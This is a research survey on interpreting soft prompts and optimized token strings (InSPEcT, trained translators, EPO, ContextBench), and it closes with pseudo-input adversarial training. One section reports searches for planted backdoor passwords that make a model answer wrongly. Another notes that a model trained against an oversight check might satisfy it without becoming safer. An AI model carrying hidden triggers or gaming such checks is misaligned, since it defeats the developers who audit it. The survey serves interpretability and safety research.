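A fair test needs a soft prompt whose correct description is already known. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a post on a researcher's website, starts from the instruction "Be concise." The researcher trained four vectors, placed at the start of the user's message, until Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, responded much as it does to that instruction. The vectors closed 97 percent of the gap between the model's predictions with and without the instruction, measured by KL divergence.

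The researcher then asked the model what the instruction at the start of the message meant. One answer mentioned summarizing "in a concise way", but others included "Rewrite." and "Continue the text". Another soft prompt made the model reply in Spanish, and every description the model gave of it was in Spanish too. The vectors affected all of the model's output, including its answers to questions about them.

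The model had even more trouble describing the arithmetic prompts that all projected to one musical symbol. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports that when asked about those vectors alone, the model produced scraps of Hebrew and Greek. Its answers became sensible when the researchers put numbers after the vectors, as in training. It described the task as finding the sum of 53 and 93 when those numbers followed the addition prompt, and wrote "Multiply 53 by 93" when they followed the multiplication prompt. The wording of the question differed slightly between the two cases, but the change from adding to multiplying very probably came from the vectors.

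A model can also describe a soft prompt badly even when the prompt works well. With the prompt for adding one-digit numbers, the model solved 96 percent of new problems, but it most often described the task as continuing a sequence.

### Copying internal states into a list of examples

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) give the model a different kind of context in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*. Their method, InSPEcT, is a version of Patchscopes, a general technique for reading activations by copying them into another prompt.

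They run a soft prompt of n vectors through the model and save the activations at its n positions in some layer ℓ. They then write a second prompt, which lists descriptions of unrelated tasks, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", and ends with n placeholder letters. As the model processes this second prompt, they overwrite the placeholders' activations at a layer ℓ\* with the saved ones:

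h(placeholderᵢ, layer ℓ\*) ← h(vᵢ, layer ℓ), for i = 1, …, n

The model then continues the text. If its later layers process the copied activations as another task description, the continuation should state that description in words.

Asking the model to describe a soft prompt often worked with Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One description of a soft prompt for rating film reviews was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The descriptions generally included more of the correct labels when the soft prompt was longer or more accurate. Ramati and colleagues left one of their five tasks out of the results because both the soft prompts for it and their descriptions worked badly.

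Some descriptions seemed to match the mistakes the model made with a soft prompt. For film reviews with five possible ratings, many descriptions listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral", and with those soft prompts the model labelled half of the "terrible" reviews "bad". However, the model might well list the same three words if a soft prompt conveyed only that the task involved ratings.

The results of a second experiment are harder to explain as guessing. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on a dataset of sentence pairs in which certain words tend to appear with certain answers for no good reason, then asked the model which features the task used for each answer. When the model's reply contained one of those words, the model also tended to choose the associated answer too often, whereas the average bias was about zero when the reply contained none of them. This is a correlation,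 and both the mentions and the bias may have increased as training went on. Nobody has changed a description, turned it back into vectors and checked that the bias changed too.

The weakest part of the method is the choice of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so there are 1,024 (32 × 32) pairs to try, and Kongsomjit and colleagues report that most give nonsense. Trying them all took about 25 minutes per task on a powerful processor. More seriously, they chose the best pair by comparing the descriptions with the correct description, which nobody has for an unknown soft prompt.

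When they chose one pair on some of their own tasks and used it on others, the descriptions contained none of the correct labels. InSPEcT described a soft prompt that sorted sentences by musical instrument as "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe". That is almost word for word one of the example tasks that Ramati and colleagues wrote for the second prompt, so the model had apparently copied its instructions without using the vectors.

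### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues avoid the search over layers by training a model for the job. Their translator is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the same model for which they trained the soft prompts. It receives a soft prompt of 20 vectors and learns to write the matching description, by minimizing

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | v₁, …, v₂₀, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct description. This requires a large number of soft prompts with known descriptions. Kongsomjit and colleagues had another language model invent 5,500 classification tasks, each with five related labels (such as star, comet, galaxy, planet and nebula) and 100 sentences per label. They trained a soft prompt for every task and used the list of labels as its description.

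On tasks held out from the translator's training, its descriptions included 80 percent of the labels. For the musical instruments, it listed all five (drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar) and added harp, cello and banjo. The three extra instruments suggest that the 80 percent may overstate how much the translator recovered from the vectors. A translator that recovered only the category "musical instruments" could list the best-known ones and include several of the labels. A useful control would be to give an ordinary model only the category name and count how many of the labels it lists.

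Unlike InSPEcT, the translator could describe soft prompts that worked badly. One prompt was meant to sort sentences into pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow. It sorted only 41 percent of the sentences correctly, but the translator listed exactly those five labels.

A second translator learned from a more varied set of 539 language tasks, using each task's written instructions as its description. Its descriptions kept 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance. On a measure of how much the answers overlap with the correct ones, the soft prompts scored about 0.70 and the descriptions 0.22. For each task, the researchers sampled ten descriptions and kept the one that worked best on the training examples. Without this selection, the descriptions scored 0.18, or 26 percent of the soft prompts' score.

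Translation errors explain only part of the low score. The original instructions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks, so even a perfect translation into such instructions would lose most of the soft prompt's performance. Some of that loss may come from details the instructions leave out, and some from the model's limited ability to follow instructions.

The translator's mistakes are fluent, so a reader who doesn't know the task can't tell them from correct descriptions. For the film reviews with five ratings, it described sorting messages into invitations, requests to share a tweet, and information. For a prompt that separates subjective from objective sentences, it found the two labels but wrongly added that the texts were Amazon reviews of food, with details about price and ingredients.

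### Vectors that take the place of a word

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* changes how the soft prompt is trained. It puts the vectors inside a short sentence frame, such as "Be ___." or "You should ___.", and switches between several frames during training. The frame already makes the sentence a command, so the vectors have to provide only its content.

For the prompt "Be concise.", the framed vectors closed 99 percent of the gap, and all the descriptions were correct. One matched the prompt exactly. The model now described the Spanish prompt in English, with answers such as "Please respond in Spanish."

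The framed vectors also produced more ordinary activations. When a sparse autoencoder reconstructed activations from a middle layer, its error on the unframed "concise" prompt was about 50 times as large as on random tokens, while its error on the framed prompt was close to normal. Of the 532 features that the real instruction activated in that layer, the unframed prompt activated 5 and the framed prompt activated 36, including features for brevity and summaries.

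Although 36 is a clear improvement, it is still less than 7 percent of 532. Some of the overlap may come from the frame rather than the vectors, since framed prompts consistently activated a feature for the position where a command verb usually appears. Putting an unrelated word in the same frame, as in "Be purple.", would show how much overlap the frame produces by itself.

The method was less convincing when there was no instruction to recover. The researcher used a steering vector to turn Gemma's helpful manner into brooding literary prose, then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. The framed prompt closed 66 percent of the gap, and an unframed one closed 76 percent. Gemma's descriptions of the framed prompt named both a real novelist ("Emulate J.G. Ballard.") and someone who doesn't exist ("Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos").

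The post interprets the names as a sign that the vectors encode the idea of becoming a character. The model could equally have produced them to fill a gap in a sentence that seems to need a name. The steering vector's strongest features concerned tone, with words such as "hypnotic" and "decadent", and none of them was active for either soft prompt. The soft prompts may therefore have produced prose similar to the steering vector's through a different mechanism. If so, even a perfect description of them would not describe the steering vector.

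An earlier method, neologism learning, also trained vectors inside a sentence. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add one new word to a model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding. Each training prompt ends with "Give me a ___ answer" and is paired with a response of the desired kind, such as a single sentence. The new word is in effect a framed soft prompt of one vector. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* suggests that models can describe these words because of the frame. This is plausible, but Hewitt and colleagues did not test the frame separately.

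They trained one word on deliberately incorrect answers. When asked what such answers were like, Gemma replied that they show "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

Asking for synonyms worked less well. The word for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and the model's most frequent synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for answers that often contain "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The synonyms fit the starting words much better than the concepts, so asking for them can have the same flaw as looking up the nearest tokens.

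The starting word doesn't always dominate the model's description. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained new words starting from "general" and got sensible synonyms from Mistral 7B, such as "brief" and "succinct" for a word trained on short answers. When they asked about a word trained on answers for children, the model sometimes gave made-up words, including "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word.

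### Using the description as a prompt

A description should at least produce the same behaviour when it replaces the vectors, as in the test for projected text. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word, had a stronger model condense the answers into one instruction, and replaced the word with that instruction. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each version closed.

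| Trained behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Incorrect answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven behaviours | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The average of 83 percent is impressive, but the 127 percent shows a problem with the test. The description that scored 127 percent is an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. A judge would mark such replies as wrong, but they are unlike the training examples, which were proper answers with false content. A high score on one measure therefore doesn't mean that the description and the vectors cause the same behaviour.

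The best-known synonym from this work is "lack", which Gemma gave for the one-sentence word. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning one that works for models but makes little sense to people. Any odd request might shorten the reply, though, so before accepting that, we'd want to see results for an unrelated word, as in "a carpet answer".

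Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use this kind of test to write the description itself. They study an effect in which a model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and another copy of the model, trained on those numbers, also comes to prefer cats. They train 128 vectors on 10,000 sequences, put the vectors where the system prompt (the developer's instructions) normally goes, and ask the model to repeat its system prompt. It often replies with something like "You are a helpful assistant".

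The paper's solution, SALVE, builds the description one sentence at a time. The model proposes 16 next sentences for each of four partial descriptions. SALVE tries all 64 resulting descriptions as real system prompts on 256 of the number sequences and keeps the four that make the numbers most probable. After up to 12 rounds, it returns the best text found.

The final text included the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, which covered four animals. The average surprise per token was 0.523 with no prompt, 0.410 with the original instruction and 0.437 with SALVE's text, so SALVE's text achieved about 76 percent of the original instruction's reduction.

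Guessing probably doesn't explain this, because number sequences give a reader no hint of cats. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini propose prompts after seeing some of the data and the scores of earlier attempts, it never identified the animal. A search over real tokens produced garbled text that closed about 63 percent of the gap but never included the animal either, so a text can predict the data well without being informative.

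SALVE uses the soft prompt only to help propose sentences, and its score measures how well a text predicts the data. Somebody checking a dataset needs that score. To explain a particular soft prompt, it would be better to score each sentence by how closely the model's output with that sentence matches its output with the soft prompt.

### Running the recipe without the soft prompt

Much of what makes a description good can come from the model writing it rather than from the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* measures this directly for its object-location prompts, using a procedure called Soft2Hard. With the soft prompt in place, the model describes the objects in each training picture. It then condenses these descriptions into one written instruction, which the researchers test without the soft prompt. As a control, they repeat every step with no soft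 prompt.

| What the model received | Average score on 20 datasets |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Instruction written without the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| Instruction written with the soft prompt | 12.5 |
| The soft prompt itself | 14.7 |

(The last figure is slightly flattering, because the researchers used test pictures to choose where to place the vectors.)

The description gained 1.7 points, or 44 percent of the soft prompt's 3.9-point gain. The control, a description written from the training pictures without the soft prompt, gained 1.4. The soft prompt therefore added 0.3 points to the description, an average over gains on ten datasets and losses on the other ten. Scores on a single dataset varied by about 28 percent between training runs, so 0.3 could easily be chance. The soft prompt may have helped on aerial photographs, where the difference was 4.1 points.

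Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found the same weakness in methods that describe activations from ordinary text. The test questions were about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes answered 38 percent correctly, and a method that trains the describing model scored 64 percent. A plain model given only the text and the question, not the activations, also scored 64 percent.

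Li and colleagues then used invented people to test which model's knowledge the answers came from. They taught one model facts about these people and asked a second model, which had never encountered them, to read the facts from the first model's activations. The second model got none right. When they taught the facts only to the second model, it gave the correct answers 12 to 50 percent of the time, although the first model didn't know them. Some of these may have been guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

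A soft prompt has no original text to read back, but the model describing it can still guess from the pictures, numbers or example tasks that come with it. Researchers can check by keeping those materials the same and replacing the soft prompt with one that has a different function, or with random vectors. If the description stays the same, it came from the materials. The arithmetic prompts did well on roughly this check, but the musical instruments prompt in InSPEcT probably would not.

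### When a correct description still explains little

Suppose the Faroese soft prompt passes the swap test, and the model describes it as "Give the Faroese name of the bird". That would be good evidence about the task, but it wouldn't show where the names came from, because the model could recognize the task from the vectors even if it had never learned any Faroese bird names.

*Concept Tokens* (2026) reports a similar split between theme and detail. A new token for an "Austral Tower" reliably made the model write about a landmark tower in Montevideo, but the model often made up plausible names, dates and heights. A description of a soft prompt might therefore capture its theme but get the facts wrong.

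A task description also omits how the model carries out the task. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learned to describe tasks but not the features the model uses to solve them, because its training descriptions did not include those features. For a film review prompt, "classify the sentiment" would be correct whether the model uses the whole review or only checks for the word "terrible".

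Readable training makes a soft prompt easier to describe, but it also changes the prompt. Someone who downloads an unframed soft prompt can't add a frame afterwards and expect the same result, because the vectors weren't trained inside one. Training a new, framed prompt for the same task produces different vectors. The two versions of "Be concise." had nearly the same effect on the model's output but very different activations, so an accurate description of one could be wrong about how the other works.

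A researcher could instead train a framed prompt to imitate the downloaded one. The description would then cover whatever the downloaded prompt did on the messages used in that training. If the downloaded prompt has another effect that appears only with rare messages, and the training included none of them, the framed prompt wouldn't learn that effect and the model couldn't describe it.

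## Searching among real tokens for strings that activate a feature

Projecting a soft prompt or asking a model to describe it turns vectors into words after the search has finished. A search can instead use only vocabulary tokens, so that its result is already text. PEZ does this only in part, since it measures the error on real tokens but still updates unconstrained vectors. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) swap the tokens themselves. They wanted a language-model counterpart of feature visualization, meaning text that strongly activates a chosen neuron and still reads more or less like English.

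### Swapping one token at a time

Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), gives each text t the score

L(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t)

Here f(t) is the neuron's activation and H(t) is the text's cross-entropy, or average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes unnatural text. No single λ suits every neuron, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps one text for each.

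In the experiments on Pythia-12B, the search starts from eight random texts of 12 tokens and repeats four steps:

1. Use the gradient to estimate, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, how much the score would change if that token stood there.
2. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, and in each copy change one random position to one of the promising tokens.
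4. Run all 256 copies through the model, and for each λ keep the one with the best actual score.

The last step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes. Replacing a token is a large change, so many promising swaps turn out to be useless. A search runs for 300 rounds, tests about 77,000 texts, and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. The search often gets stuck, so every 30 rounds it discards all but one of the texts.

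One neuron in layer 10 responds to phrases that introduce examples. A text ending in "so for example" gave it an activation of 7.34 with a cross-entropy of 3.48. The text "following column: Thedate\*KKril%). example," gave 10.16 with a cross-entropy of 8.16. Each text's score is its activation minus λ times its cross-entropy. With λ at 0.1, the scores are 6.99 and 9.34, so the garbled text scores higher. With λ at 1, they are 3.86 and 2.00, so the readable one does. Pieces of Pythia's training text of the same length have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so by this measure the first text is ordinary and the second is far outside natural data.

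### The same neuron at several levels of fluency

EPO returns a series of texts, and comparing them can change how we interpret a neuron. These four come from a single search on a neuron in layer 27:

| Perplexity | Activation | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.11 | wont get it. I think Jace is the best. |
| 29 | 2.27 | wont get it. I think Jace is the best m |
| 62 | 3.02 | wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m |
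| 1,204 | 4.52 | naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m |

The texts suggest that the neuron responds to the start of a word beginning with "m" after a phrase like "the best". The first two texts differ only in their last token, so replacing the full stop with "m" accounts for the whole rise in activation. The least fluent text no longer mentions Jace but keeps "the", an adjective and the "m". Someone who saw only the third text might instead guess that the neuron responds to fans discussing a contestant. The explanation involving "m" is still a guess from one search. To test it on real text, a researcher would need words that the tokenizer splits after the "m", which it does not do for common words such as "man".

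For the "example" neuron, the less natural texts suggested how the neuron might work. It responded strongly to "ie example, if" and "for EX'd example", which combine several ways of introducing an example. Thompson and colleagues infer that the neuron detects several phrases separately and that their effects add up. It also responded to "ejemplo", the Spanish word for "example", and to misspellings such as "exmaple". A researcher would have to scan a lot of text to find these.

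However, the neuron also responds to many unrelated texts, with activations of up to 5. Nearly all the texts that activate it more strongly concern examples, so a description based on the highest activations would be wrong about much of what the neuron does. The search is also unreliable. In 60 runs from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran it once could have missed the pattern. For a neuron in layer 3, the texts mixed words like "modules" with numbered lists and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron does.

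It is also unclear how often EPO works better than searching existing text. On the "example" neuron, it produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the strongest examples in 500 million tokens of training text, at the same level of fluency. But when the target was a random direction in the model's activations and EPO's texts had to stay within the normal range of cross-entropy, the best passages from 100 million tokens did slightly better.

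### Two improvements and a benchmark

Changing one token at a time makes it hard to replace a word that consists of two tokens, because changing either one alone produces nonsense. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tried to solve this by having a language model rewrite larger parts of the text during the search. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current texts, and GPT-4o proposes more natural ones. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, along with a random selection of the others, and a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text replaces the rest. In both cases, EPO then continues from the new texts.

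The benchmark has 715 tasks. In 205, a method has to activate a given sparse autoencoder feature. In another 500, it has to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that a different word becomes likely at the end, and in the remaining 10, it has to recover a trigger that researchers planted in a model.

For the features, the table gives each method's average peak activation, where 1 is the highest activation among examples from a large text collection. The averages include only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

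| Method | Average peak activation | Features on which EPO-Inpainting did better |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | – |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 56% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 60% |
| Token search with no fluency penalty | 2.11 | 92% |
| Strongest examples from the text collection | 0.85 | 97% |
| GPT-4o, given those examples and a description of the feature | 0.45 | 99% |

All three versions of EPO clearly beat the dataset examples and GPT-4o, but the improvements over plain EPO are much less certain. These results cover 102 features of Gemma 2 2B, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 60 percent figure is 50.5 to 69.6 percent. When the target was the average activation over the whole text instead of the peak activation, the order reversed, with medians of 4.1 for EPO, 2.8 for EPO-Assist and 1.6 for EPO-Inpainting.

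The standard of fluency is also generous. A cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, so a text can count as fluent and still look like gibberish. (The measure itself seems sound, since it closely matched the ratings that five people gave to 80 texts.)

Some of the results corrected existing descriptions of features. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, had a misleading description of a feature that mostly responds to the number 1. The texts GPT-4o wrote from that description hardly activated the feature, while the EPO methods found the number. For another feature, the dataset examples were mostly about recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more.

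In the story tasks, GPT-4o did better than EPO-Assist on 83 percent of the stories. That comparison favours GPT-4o, which knew the word it was supposed to make likely, whereas the GPT-4o inside EPO-Assist did not. EPO-Assist did better than plain EPO on 69 percent. (EPO-Inpainting did not take part, because these tasks give no separate score for each token.)

Plain EPO also took shortcuts. It put the target word straight into the sentence in 8 of 20 sampled stories, compared with 2 for EPO-Assist. One story described a politician's healthcare plan that economists found to be either "rash" or "sound". To make "rash" more likely, EPO wrote a sentence about shingles, fever and headache. This sentence would be useless to a writer, but it shows researchers that the medical sense of "rash" can raise the word's probability even where that meaning doesn't fit.

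### The planted trigger or another string that works

Models with planted triggers are useful because somebody knows in advance what the search should find, which isn't true of an ordinary neuron. Graham and colleagues trained three models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". They then searched for texts that made wrong answers more likely.

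EPO found the one-word password in 5.1 percent of cases, and the search with no fluency penalty found it in 2.5 percent. Neither found the password when it was two or three words long. Graham and colleagues report these rates only for the two older methods, so we don't know whether their improved versions would do better. For a model that reacts to news headlines from 2023, GPT-4o gave EPO's texts an average rating of 1.1 out of 10 for how closely they resembled such headlines.

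The longer passwords are hard to find because "blooming" alone may have no effect on the model. In that case, a search that changes one token at a time gets no signal when it has found part of the password. Graham and colleagues got much better results when they used existing examples of a trigger to give the search a more direct target inside the model, but someone looking for an unknown trigger has no such examples.

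Many of the texts that missed the password still produced some wrong answers. One began "Japanese women embody and project strength and", which has no apparent connection to flowers or to the questions. Others added a new question or task before the original one, which confused the model. These alternative triggers are good evidence that such inputs exist, but they don't reveal what the researchers had trained the model to react to. A developer who found one and trained the model to ignore it might leave the planted password working.

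### Whether unreadable strings carry meaning

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* that we can learn how a model reads from strings of real tokens that don't form a sentence. They took ordinary sentences and searched for unreadable versions from which two small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, could reconstruct the originals. Each search started from the original words in shuffled order, with exclamation marks scattered among them. One sentence, about a rise in a company's share price, became a jumble of code symbols, German word fragments and pieces of the original.

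They then gave these versions to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions in plain English about them. Some of the texts stated facts about things that don't exist, so the models could not answer from memory. Others were easy maths problems.

| What the model read | Correct answers, invented facts | Correct answers, maths |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 98% | 88% |
| Original words shuffled, with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
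| Unreadable version | 80% | 54% |

The unreadable versions also worked on models with different weights, so their effect can't come only from quirks in the weights of the two models used for the search. Keywords explain part of the result. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the strings still contain words from the original, and that the method worked much worse when they removed those words. But the shuffled versions contain the same words and did far worse, so the search must have added something. It may have put the words in a more helpful order, or the apparent noise around them may matter. Testing only the original words from an unreadable version, in the order the search gave them, would help to separate these explanations.

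Duan and colleagues also trained models on the strings. They took 1,000 instructions with good answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and replaced them with unreadable versions, leaving the answers in normal English. Three models trained on these pairs won between 47 and 52 percent of comparisons with the same models trained on the readable instructions.

Models can learn a lot from the answers alone. On a broad set of test questions, Llama 3 8B scored 55.7 percent after training with readable instructions, 54.7 percent with unreadable ones and 51.6 percent with none, so the unreadable text contributed about three points. The evidence that unreadable text helps is stronger for Llama 3 70B, which scored 76.0, 74.8 and 63.1 percent under the same conditions.

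### Tokens that a model ignores

If many tokens in a garbled string have no effect, a researcher who tries to interpret all of them will find meanings that aren't there. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) measured how many tokens can be removed without changing the model's output. They searched for ten-token strings that made Pythia 6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a Wikipedia passage did. They found 208, then deleted tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same.

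Removing unnecessary tokens shortened 73 percent of the strings and eliminated about a fifth of all the tokens. The removed tokens were often digits, punctuation or bits of code. The search has to fill all ten places, so it probably leaves harmless tokens in the extra ones.

Natural text contained even more unnecessary tokens. The Wikipedia passages averaged 39 tokens, and 61 percent of those tokens could be removed without changing the continuation. Longer passages make removal easier, but 95 percent of the passages also lost at least one of their last ten tokens. So ignoring much of the input seems to be normal for these models. It may be less common with garbled strings in models trained to follow instructions, since the strings for OLMo 7B Instruct, one such model, lost an average of only 0.4 of their ten tokens.

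Rakotonirina and colleagues also tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace, though deleting them changed the continuation. Others could be replaced only by tokens with a similar meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token could almost never be replaced, and it usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation.

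Some replacements changed the output in a sensible way. One garbled string contained "Phoenix" and made the model write about the largest city in Arizona. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" made it write about the largest city in Canada. The tendency was weak overall, but it suggests that at least some garbled strings have parts with their own meanings.

An experiment by Melamed and colleagues seems to contradict this. Replacing a single token with the marker for an unknown word generally changed the model's responses more when the prompt was one of their garbled "evil twins" than when it was readable. The two results may be compatible, because the marker adds something strange to the text and a deletion doesn't. Melamed and colleagues also measured any shift in the probabilities of the responses, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues checked only whether the most likely continuation stayed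 the same.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, combined the two approaches by deleting tokens and measuring the shift in probabilities. For a model trained only on children's stories and the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search found a string beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw". Deleting the string's final full stop caused a shift of 16.2, deleting "Bee" caused a shift of 2.8, and deleting any other token caused a shift of at most 0.8. In the readable sentence, deleting the full stop also caused the largest shift, 14.8, but deleting "Tom" caused a shift of 7.7.

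Other results in the same study cast doubt on using such strings to explain normal processing. In 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights, a simple classifier could reliably tell garbled prompts from readable ones using a few activations, even though both led to similar responses. In the versions trained to follow instructions, the predictions read from the two prompts diverged in the middle layers and became similar again only in the last few. A model can therefore respond similarly to a garbled string and a sentence while processing them differently in between, much as GoogLeNet did with synthetic images and photographs.

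### One neuron and three sets of sentences

Real sentences can mislead just as badly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag. Anyone who used just one of these sources would have confidently identified a pattern that did not hold in the other two.

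Neuron 221 was not unusual. People who examined the top ten sentences for 25 neurons agreed on a pattern in 80 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for randomly chosen sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the activations seemed as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82 percent of cases. A clear theme among a direction's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction to represent that theme.

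Bolukbasi and colleagues give several reasons for the illusion. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction come from a different region for each dataset. BERT also puts similar sentences close together. If one sentence about a song is far along a direction, its neighbours probably are too, and they will look like a pattern even if the direction has nothing to do with songs. People also tend to see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators found far more patterns than others.

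The frequency of some words rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction in all four datasets, so not every pattern was an illusion. Steady trends across all four appeared in only 1.9 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 23 to 30 percent within a single dataset, but 1.9 percent is still far more than chance would produce.

The obvious remedy is to use varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this for neurons that promote a particular next word, using top examples from at least two parts of the Pile, a large, mixed text collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations, and therefore all its top examples, came from only one kind of text.

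### Using dataset examples and synthesized text together

A search can try combinations of tokens that nobody has written and that a dataset therefore lacks, but it tends to end at extreme inputs. Dataset examples and search results can each suggest tests that the other would not. The sparse autoencoder feature that the researcher labelled "Faroese" shows how this might work.

The researcher would start with Faroese text from several sources, such as newspapers, song lyrics and web forums, along with Icelandic, Danish and English text. The sample should also include passages that activate the feature moderately, since the "example" neuron behaved quite differently below an activation of 5. If the pattern changes from one source to the next, it is too early to label the feature.

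The next step is to run EPO from many random starts and compare the results at several levels of fluency. If nearly all the texts contain the letter "ð" but few contain a whole Faroese word, the feature may respond to the letter rather than the language. Icelandic also uses "ð", so a researcher can test this by measuring the feature's activation on Icelandic articles. Comparing Faroese only with English would not reveal the problem, because English does not use the letter.

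If the synthesized texts also contain a fragment of computer code, a researcher can delete it to see whether it affects the feature there, and insert it into ordinary sentences to see whether it has any effect in normal text. If the fragment affects the feature only among other garbled tokens, it helps explain how the feature can be activated, but not what the feature responds to in Faroese newspapers. The researcher can also take a real sentence that activates the feature and swap one word at a time, as in the pair of texts about Jace, to find out which part of the sentence matters.

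One pass through a large text collection can provide examples for thousands of features at once, whereas EPO has to run separately for each one. At 200 seconds per run, 60 runs on a single neuron take more than three hours. It therefore makes sense to collect dataset examples for every feature and run EPO only on the few that an important conclusion depends on.

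## Judging whether a failure found inside the model can be caused by text

A user can type the result of a search over real tokens, but not a soft prompt or a steering vector. Suppose a developer adds a steering vector to the activations of a customer-service model, and the model starts answering English questions in Faroese. The developer knows that the model can fail this way, but not whether anything a customer types could cause it. Some researchers think developers should train such failures away regardless, while others warn that such failures are weak evidence of what users can do.

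### Describing inputs that nobody can write yet

Testers can only try inputs they can write. A medical chatbot might give dangerous advice about a disease that doctors first identify in 2031, but nobody can write a patient's messages about it today because nobody knows the symptoms. In 2019 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger discussed a way to look for such failures. An adversary, which could be an AI model, only has to describe the situation, for example "the patient has a disease that no textbook mentions". They call this description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation, and training penalizes the model if it would.

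Christiano wanted to limit the descriptions that the adversary may use. "An input that contains X" is fair, but "an input that would make the model want to harm people" is not, because no model could pass that test. Hubinger replaced this limit with a probability, so that far-fetched descriptions count for less:

P(failure) ≈ max over α of P(α) · P(failure | α)

Here α is a description, P(α) is the probability that an input in real use fits it, and P(failure | α) is the probability that the model fails on an input that fits. Suppose a description fits 1 in 1,000,000 conversations and the model fails in half of those. Then P(α) × P(failure | α) = 0.000001 × 0.5 = 0.0000005, or one in two million. A chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day would fail in this way about five times a day.

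The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes a failure, so it can't be higher than the total probability of failure. The two are equal if every input that causes a failure fits the description. If a model has 1,000 unrelated weaknesses of the same size, the product includes only one of them, and the total probability of failure is about 1,000 times higher.

Nobody can measure P(failure | α) by running the model, because there is no actual input to run it on. In Hubinger's version, people working with a more capable version of the model estimate it by examining the model's internals. They start out unsure, so a model they can't inspect doesn't pass. Hubinger concluded that the approach depends on better tools for seeing inside models. A model trained against such a check might also learn to satisfy it without becoming safer.

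The formula also helps to explain why causing a failure with a steering vector doesn't establish that customers could encounter it. If the customer-service model answers in Faroese every time the developer adds the vector, P(failure | α) is 1. But customers can't add vectors, so P(α) is 0 and the product is also 0. The failure matters to customers only if α is described more broadly, such as "an input that puts the model in roughly this state", and some real text fits that description.

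### Training against altered activations

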